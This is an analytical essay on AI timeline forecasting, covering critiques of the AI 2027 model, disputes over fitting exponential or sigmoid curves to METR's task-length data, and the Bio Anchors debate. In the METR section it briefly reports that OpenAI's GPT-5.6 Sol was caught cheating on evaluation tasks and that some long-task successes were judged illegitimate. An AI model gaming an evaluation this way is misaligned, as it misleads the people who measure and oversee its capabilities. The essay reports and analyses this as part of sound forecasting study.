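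The disagreement is then about the minimum standard a model must meet, and counting rivals cannot settle it. A model's complexity is justified if it does something that a simple default does not. The simple default here was METR's steady trend, which Lifland suggested titotal might prefer. FutureSearch had also used the same list of steps to produce later dates, published on the same page as the forecasters' own. So even the claim that nobody had done better needed an argument. In June 2025 there was little evidence to judge that claim, because the models' forecasts differed mostly about years that had not arrived.

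Another of Mowshowitz's remarks counts against demanding a rival model. The economist Tyler Cowen had cited the critique as proof that people who warn about AI should submit their models to traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that the critique *was* peer review, and that the system was working. One of his readers objected that journals review work before publishing it, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it before anyone had reviewed it this way. Either way, a journal editor expects a referee to list a paper's errors and doesn't ask for a better paper.

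### What the critique changed

In May 2025, before titotal published, Lifland revised both of the model's methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson, who did not necessarily endorse the result. The largest revision took better account of diminishing returns in software research. Together, the revisions moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the other. These shifts were larger than the effect of any single fault titotal found, and they too came from a critic's suggestions rather than a competing forecast.

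Lifland and Kokotajlo at first replied to titotal that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later added that he now thought it plausible that the resulting changes would move it significantly. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which the AI Futures Project attributes to corrections to the model and to evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The published record does not show how much of the shift was due to titotal. By November Lifland's median was 2035, after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August, and then to 2030.

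The group released the new model on 31 December 2025. That month it also added a disclaimer to the old forecast, saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement and was highly uncertain. During the dispute Lifland had hesitated to add such a warning because he feared many readers would conclude the forecast was useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, reported earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, which is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

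By August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend was, which led to vastly different results. This is close to what titotal had argued fourteen months earlier. The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, until around the spring of 2028.

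A method based on AI companies' revenue and the old time-horizon method gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It deserves some weight, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before settling his inputs for it.

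In August, the forecasters compared *AI 2027* with what had happened and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This estimate does not depend on the curve that titotal attacked. They calculated that at 75% of the pace, an automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. They also judged the scenario's account of early 2026, in which AI automates much coding, to be very accurate. A reader can therefore accept every fault titotal found and still think the scenario's dates are roughly right, based on evidence that did not come from the 2025 model.

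In August Lifland still thought his own 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the original model's December 2028. But if an automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028, as Kokotajlo's figures imply, *AI 2027* will have been only about a year early. It will have come that close even though the model published to support it had a bug that shifted its forecast by nine months, a benchmark fit that the simulation did not use, and a curve whose end date barely depended on its starting point.

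## What does a competing curve prove? The dispute over AI task lengths

Titotal drew six curves through METR's measurements and endorsed none of them. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania proposed one of their own in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the same kind of data and found that the fastest growth was already over. Within three months, METR had measured a system whose time horizon was about five times the curve's ceiling.

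### How METR builds its chart

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without usable times, it relies on experts' estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the length of the task. If t is the task's length, h the system's horizon and β a measure of steepness, the curve is

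P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the probability of success is 50%. But a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

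METR then plots the horizons of leading systems against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling makes a straight line. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and forecast that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at seven months, but since 2023 it was only 131 days.

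METR added the chart's last point on 8 May 2026, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not put the model on the chart.

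### A sigmoid that had already turned

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that there was no sign of slowing and that any inflection point was far in the future.

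The sigmoid also seemed to fit much better, with a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. They correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

But the two figures are not comparable, because Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising squared error in minutes, whereas METR had minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, predicting twice the true horizon counts as the same error whether that horizon is two seconds or two hours. In minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest systems because their horizons are much longer.

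GPT-2's horizon was 2.4 seconds, according to METR's early figures as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*. A curve that predicted 24 seconds would be ten times too high, but it would miss by 0.36 minutes and add 0.13 to the total squared error. A curve that overestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% would miss by 17 minutes and add 299, about 2,300 times as much. If the errors were measured in logarithms instead of minutes, the tenfold mistake would add almost 600 times as much as the 10% one.

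A sigmoid can therefore fit well when error is measured in minutes and still be far off for older systems. For example, one sigmoid has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 215 minutes and an initial doubling time of 92 days. It comes within about 12 minutes of METR's original figure for each of the five systems from 2025. But it puts GPT-4's horizon at half a minute, when METR measured 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second.

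### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second model, with a more interesting argument behind it. They thought that the basic abilities of language models had been levelling off when companies began training models to reason step by step, and that this had kept overall progress going. In their formula the two abilities multiply:

h(t) = γ₁ × b(t) × [1 + γ₂ × r(t)]

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. If b and r are both sigmoids, one can start rising steeply as the other levels off, and their product can look like a single exponential for years.

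They proved a version of this for any number of equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. With two sigmoids, the product at first grows like e^(2x), then like e^x after the first levels off, and stops growing after the second does. METR's data showed growth speeding up after 2023. The simplified version does not allow this, but the fitted model can reproduce it because its two sigmoids may differ in steepness. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. On this view, extending METR's trend assumes that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming.

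The error figures do little to support this model. Ge and colleagues reported an error of 203.69 when b and r were sigmoids and 2,874.67 when they were exponentials, and concluded that sigmoid growth was more plausible. But if γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version turns into a simple exponential like METR's, whose error was 339.93. A flexible formula should never have a larger error than a simpler one it contains, provided that the fitting minimises that error. The exponential version's error was eight times larger because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the record of successes and failures on individual tasks instead. For the same reason, the product of two sigmoids had seven times the error of the single sigmoid. They acknowledged that these comparisons were not fair.

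They also wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. So far, this is an undercutting objection. But they also argued that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, and they titled the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. That title makes a rebutting claim, which needs much stronger evidence than an undercutting objection does.

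### What METR measured next

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which the single sigmoid placed at 6 June 2025. METR's figures on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the curve must have levelled off at roughly 200 minutes. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate did not settle whether the ceiling was too low, because its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so included 200.

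Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces later estimates from METR's data file:

| System | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
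| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

These estimates use METR's enlarged set of tasks, which raised the figures for some recent systems, GPT-5's by as much as 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about five hours. Four of the six systems are compatible with that ceiling, Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly is not, and even the bottom of Claude Mythos Preview's interval is far above it. METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so undetected cheating may have inflated the longest horizons, but it is hard to see how that could make the results fit a ceiling of five hours, let alone three.

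The single sigmoid was therefore wrong. The product of two sigmoids has not been tested in the same way, because it stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026 and the chart has no later points. The best evidence against it is METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

The seven-month trend also did poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Two doublings in the next 14 months would have given four hours by April 2026, less than half the lower bound of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. Doubling every 131 days would have given about nine hours, just inside the interval. Ge and colleagues were right to doubt that the old trend would continue, but growth sped up rather than slowing as their curve implied.

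None of this refutes the claim that growth will level off at some point. Suppose a reader gave a 30% chance that horizons would level off before reaching a working month, about 167 hours, and spread that 30% evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over ceilings from 3 to 167 hours. A horizon of 17 hours rules out the ceilings below it, which held 43% of that probability. The chance that horizons level off before a working month then falls from 30% to about 20%.

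### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR does not fit a logistic curve to its chart, for much the same reason that titotal gave in the case of RE-Bench: early data leave the ceiling almost undetermined. A small example shows the problem. Let a quantity start at 1 and at first double in every period. If its ceiling is L, the logistic curve is

y(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 2,000 | No ceiling |
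|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 16 |
| 6 | 49 | 62 | 64 |
| 8 | 113 | 227 | 256 |
| 10 | 167 | 677 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 191 | 1,344 | 4,096 |

After four periods the three curves are within 7% of one another, though one will soon stop at 200 and another will grow to ten times that. A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling follows an exponential at first, but by its inflection point it is only half as high as that exponential. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), put the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent systems. With that much error, a single measurement might not reveal the slowdown until the curve had passed its inflection point. Several measurements together would reveal it sooner, especially because comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than the horizons.

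*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why a sigmoid's ceiling is hard to predict from early data. One force drives growth and another damps it, and early data contain a lot of information about the first but almost none about the second. If the damping sets in only once the quantity has reached half its ceiling, growth is perfectly exponential until then, and even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point would not reveal where the ceiling is.

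One of their tests used five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a curve whose ceiling was 1. They allowed ceilings from 0 to 2, and the average estimate over 500 trials was 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known in advance. The closeness of these averages to 1 is less encouraging than it looks, because 1 was also the midpoint of the allowed range. Estimates from single trials were far less certain.

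Forecasters who fit sigmoids too early tend to mistakenly place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a July 2020 paper that projected 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, when the eventual number was at least ten times as high. They recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound.

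Ge and colleagues could reply that their data extended beyond the inflection point, where the fit should become more reliable. In a small numerical experiment, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the fitting procedure failed on points from before the inflection and succeeded once the points went far enough past it. But only three of the 15 systems came after 6 June 2025. Growth did seem to be slowing across those three, which had task lengths of 109, 138 and 173 minutes, but adding Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last of them, removed the apparent slowdown.

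### Solar panels, birth rates and aeroplanes

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame" and official projections of solar power second place. A chart he credits to A. E. Hoekstra compares projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook with what countries built. The reports repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing. Although the agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on stated policies rather than as forecasts, a reader who had used them as forecasts would have underestimated new installations for years.

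The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates came third. They repeatedly showed the decline slowing, but it continued at the same pace. Alexander adds that South Korea's rate may have finally flattened in 2025, while Chile's and Colombia's were still falling. His chart shows a single line for each projection, so it is better evidence that the UN's central estimates were too high than that the UN was overconfident.

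His counterexample is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine. Each generation improved quickly, reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. The record dates from 1976, when the trend was about 70 years old. Lindy's law would have given the trend an even chance of lasting another 70 years. This history resembles the second model in Ge and colleagues' paper, in which growth looks continuous until no new technology arrives to replace the last.

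These cases do not show how often predictions of a plateau are right, because Alexander chose the first three as examples of failure. Predictions about oil have been both right and wrong. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970 and stayed below that level for more than four decades. World output kept rising while later forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak.

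Even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years, and every year someone predicts that it will end within 12 months. That person will be wrong 19 times and then right. The failures mostly reflect how long the trend lasted, and they don't show that it would last forever. But the method could not distinguish the trend's final year from the others, which is a good reason to ignore its latest prediction.

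### A better estimate of the same trend

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised METR's chart on different grounds, asking whether METR had estimated each system's horizon well. METR's method assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

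To test their two models, they divided the tasks into 79 families of related problems and split the families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the successes and failures in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions with four proper scoring rules, each weighted in three ways. Both models had a lower average error than an improved version of METR's own method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

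This comparison avoids the main fault in Ge and colleagues' table, because every model predicted the same unseen results and was scored the same way. But it concerns new tasks, not new systems. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates to fit their models, and they wrote of the exponential growth that "we do not challenge it here". They found that their direct measure of each system's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduced METR's original points. They warned that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If so, a future bend in the chart could come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

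### What a rival curve needs

What a rival curve has to do depends on the claim it is meant to support. To show that the data don't settle the forecast, it only has to fit them about as well as the standard curve, on the same measure, and lead to a different forecast, even if nobody believes that forecast. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the same results in the same way, and their scores were nearly equal. Steady exponential growth reached month-long tasks in September 2028 on average and one of the accelerating curves did so in November 2027, but the curve with a ceiling almost never reached them. When Kwa objected that earlier data might distinguish the curves, Moss added the older systems, and the scores were still close.

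A critic who wants to make a plateau more *probable* needs evidence that would be less likely if growth were going to continue, such as data that the curve's author had not seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of several records, including METR's horizons, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Across the three records that showed a speed-up, the best-scoring curve had separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep. That supports Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning changed the pace of progress, but it does not show how their sigmoid would have done, because none of the eight curves levelled off.

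The other source is knowledge of what sets the limit, such as the size of an atom for Moore's law or the size of the population for an epidemic. For AI, the equivalent would be a reason to think that training models to reason would yield little further improvement and that nothing comparable would replace it. Ge and colleagues called this the real question and left it to people who know the field better. Without an answer, the ceiling in their model came from the curve shape they had chosen and a few recent measurements.

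They published a curve specific enough to be proved wrong, which titotal had declined to do. When the curve failed, their underlying objection became easy to dismiss, although it had never depended on the sigmoid being true. METR's data in February 2026 were compatible with very different futures, and task lengths then grew faster than the seven-month trend they had set out to criticise.

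## What should we believe once a forecast's method is discredited? The case of Bio Anchors

A reader who stops trusting a forecasting model still needs some view of when the technology will arrive. One simple way to combine a model with a default forecast is to average them:

probability = w × (the model's figure) + (1 − w) × (the default's figure)

The weight w is the reader's trust in the model, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the invented case, the research group's model gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and the default gives 20%. A reader who trusts the two equally gets 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. If the critic then persuades the reader to give the model no weight, the probability falls to 20%.

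The probability falls only because the default is lower than the model's figure. With a default of 80%, the reader would start at 70%, and the same objection would raise the probability to 80%. Likewise, if a model's median is 2060 and the default median is 2040, a reader who comes to trust the model less should expect the technology sooner.

Replacing a model with a default that has the same median can still change the forecast if the default is more spread out. If a model's dates follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance of arrival by 2030 is about 2.3%. With a default centred on the same year and a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance is about 16%. A reader who switches from the model to the default now thinks arrival by 2030 is about seven times as likely, and the same is true of arrival after 2070.

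Open Philanthropy's Bio Anchors report appeared in 2020. Several critics soon attacked its method, and by 2026 people could check many of its inputs.

### How Cotra reached the 2050s

Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who wrote the report, estimated when somebody could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. Her calculation, which Alexander went through in 2022 on Astral Codex Ten, began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The middle of that range comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly once a second and doing about one operation each time. Cotra assumed that an AI would be somewhat less efficient than the brain and would need 10¹⁶ operations per second.

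Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knew how much a brain-sized one would take. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra used six comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
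| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| The human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights leave 10% unassigned. "Horizon" here means how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, which is different from METR's time horizon. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company. For the childhood anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ living animals and 10⁵ operations per second for each. She treated every animal as a nematode worm, on the grounds that the others hardly affect the total.

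She then estimated three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation, which was about a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, would halve every 2.5 years. The most anyone would spend on training one system would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP.

A simplified version, with one anchor and no uncertainty, shows how the trends combine. An AI that needs 10³³ operations would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars, in 2020. By 2040, the computation needed and the price of computation would each have halved eight times, dividing the cost by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. The most anyone would spend would have doubled 7.5 times since 2025, to about $180 billion. Somebody could therefore afford the AI around 2040.

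Cotra's full model covered all six anchors, with a wide range around each, and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded these results to about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and recalled that they had been close to her overall view. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the median changed to 2090 under her conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones.

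### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one is no guide to the other. He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. He says people see that such a forecast is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use power, and that they would reject Cotra's comparison too if they knew as much about how brains and future AIs compute.

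Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who reasons that a ship as big as the Moon could travel through space, as the Moon does. The scientist underestimates the Moon's diameter by a factor of ten, assumes that ships will go on doubling in length every 18 years, and predicts that they will be as big as the Moon in 2052. The forecast extrapolates ship length, which is easy to measure, and leaves out the invention of rockets.

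In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Karnofsky said that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts had the same record as computation. He meant that AI systems had improved steadily as their computing power grew, and had begun to recognise images and speech as that power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a good reason to track computation rather than electricity, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular figure for how much computation AGI needs.

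Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Yudkowsky gave this agreement little weight, arguing that doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several ways does not make it right. It was also weaker evidence than it looked, because every anchor relied on the same three trends. An error in one trend would move all six dates in the same direction.

Yudkowsky objected in particular to one of those trends, the rate at which algorithms improve. If better algorithms had halved the computation needed every two to three years, then the algorithms of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the system that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Yudkowsky did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. If he was right, Cotra had assumed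 that algorithms improve more slowly than they do.

A test on chess programs suggests why people could disagree about this. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, found that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, a modest gain over two decades. But more computing power alone could not bring a 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so algorithmic progress looks far larger when measured by what the newest programs can do.

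The underlying disagreement was about what limits AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher, defended the emphasis on computing power. He thought that computing power had driven most of the progress, and that researchers usually find new methods once they have enough of it to experiment with. Yudkowsky thought that the necessary knowledge advanced unpredictably and independently of computing power. He expected someone to find an approach that needed less computing power long before Cotra's became affordable.

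Yudkowsky also noticed that 2050 was thirty years after 2020. Charles Platt, a writer, had joked that AI forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, which became known as Platt's law, and Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had let her reach the usual answer. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fit the rule very well. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and whose medians were 15 years or less. He added that if AI does arrive by the middle of the century, thirty years would have been quite a good guess for much of the past few decades. Platt's law is at most a reason to suspect that a forecaster chose the inputs to suit the answer, and it gives us no better date.

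### Does doubt push the date back?

Much of Yudkowsky's dialogue is about what he should believe, given that he might be wrong. A character, Humbali, keeps telling him to move towards Open Philanthropy's forecast. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner, so he must put more probability on each of the next few years, which gives his distribution lower entropy (it is less spread out). Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky admits he may be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely, which will move his median later.

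Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case, which shows that a forecast can be vague about the distant future but very confident about the near future. Suppose someone reasons that humans went about 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. That forecast is extremely spread out, but it implies a chance of roughly 99% that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

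Humbali then says that a median thirty years away expresses about as much uncertainty as anyone can have, and that everybody should move towards it when in doubt. In terms of the formula, he insists that his own forecast is the default. Yudkowsky regards it as one guess among many, and a badly reasoned one, so his doubts about his own view give him no reason to move towards it. He accepts that he could be wrong in either direction, and he already pushes his dates back a little because events tend to take longer than he expects. He does not accuse Open Philanthropy of arguing like Humbali.

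This is a sound reply to Humbali, but it does not show that Yudkowsky's own expectation was well founded. He gave readers little to check. He avoided naming years because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and that early dates would damage people's mental health. In 2022, Alexander compared Yudkowsky's view to "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it" when he wondered whether to move towards it.

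Readers who accepted Yudkowsky's attack on the method could therefore reach very different forecasts. Alexander's default came mostly from the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI experts, which gave dates similar to Cotra's, so dropping her report would hardly have changed his forecast. A reader whose default was Davidson's estimate, based only on the years and resources already spent without success, would have lowered their probability of advanced AI by 2100 from almost 80% towards 20%. If that reader had trusted Cotra's and Davidson's estimates equally, their probability would have been about 50%. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's intuitions would have moved to an earlier date.

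### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky gave up much of the ground that critics were attacking. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of what he had heard about the report's weaknesses. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the huge exercise in trial and error that Cotra had modelled. He also expected shortages of suitable data and training environments to matter as well as computing power. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on future temperatures, he wrote, but Cotra's calculation left out factors that were almost certain to be important. He valued it as a guide to which opinions were reasonable:

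| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

He arrived at his 50% probability for 2060 informally. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered this to 50% because he thought forecasts of such an event carried some burden of proof.

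His argument for the lower limits was that by 2060 somebody could afford the largest training runs anyone was likely to need, and by 2100 as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Cotra's report had argued similarly that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably take it, unless they have already found a cheaper one. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, even if nobody ever uses it. Cotra expected her figures to be too high for the next few years, when other obstacles might remain, and too low for the 2070s, by which time someone would probably have found a different route. Overall, she treated them as a central estimate.

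This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will build AI in the way Cotra described, but it assumes that the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work, given decades of further innovation. Events since then have favoured Karnofsky, as neural networks descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4. However, companies also trained those networks to reason step by step, and Yudkowsky's guess was about the old design and training methods.

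Karnofsky's upper limits had much less support. A calculation of when one route becomes affordable does not rule out someone finding a faster one. He acknowledged in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that his case against early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them, together with the burden of proof. He also said that people who expected AI soon on other grounds would find no reason in the report to change their minds. Still, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved to mid-2028. If Kokotajlo is even roughly right, Karnofsky's 50% limit was probably too low.

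### What happened to the inputs

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about most things, including the importance of larger training runs, but he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. To find out what had gone wrong, he used John Crox's comparison of earlier assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI.

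Crox had examined Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson estimated the computation needed for AGI in the same way as Cotra but also modelled how AI would speed up AI research. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it had grown 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing power but far off on algorithmic progress. They had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency had roughly tripled each year. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

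The simplified calculation for an AI that needs 10³³ operations shows how much depends on this one rate:

| Assumed algorithmic progress | Year the AI becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Computation needed halves every 2.5 years | 2040 |
| Computation needed halves every 16 months | 2036 |
| Efficiency triples every year | 2030 |

By comparison, cutting the requirement a thousandfold, from 10³³ to 10³⁰ operations, moves the original date only from 2040 to 2032. An error in a rate that compounds every year mattered more than even a huge error in an anchor, including the one critics mocked for relying on nematodes.

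Cotra had based the rate mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 needed to match the best system of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at a simple image test, whereas nobody had yet built a transformative AI to improve on. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching an old image classifier was an easy task, and progress at the frontier of AI turned out to be much faster. Cotra had said that she did very little research on this input and spent less time on it than on the other main parts of the model.

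Alexander's test in 2022 had not revealed the problem. He changed several inputs at once and found that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. But he had assumed faster algorithmic progress, a slower fall in the price of computing power, and a tenfold cut in maximum spending. The first change makes the median earlier and the other two make it later, so he would have learned more by changing one input at a time.

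### Corrections and doubts about the review

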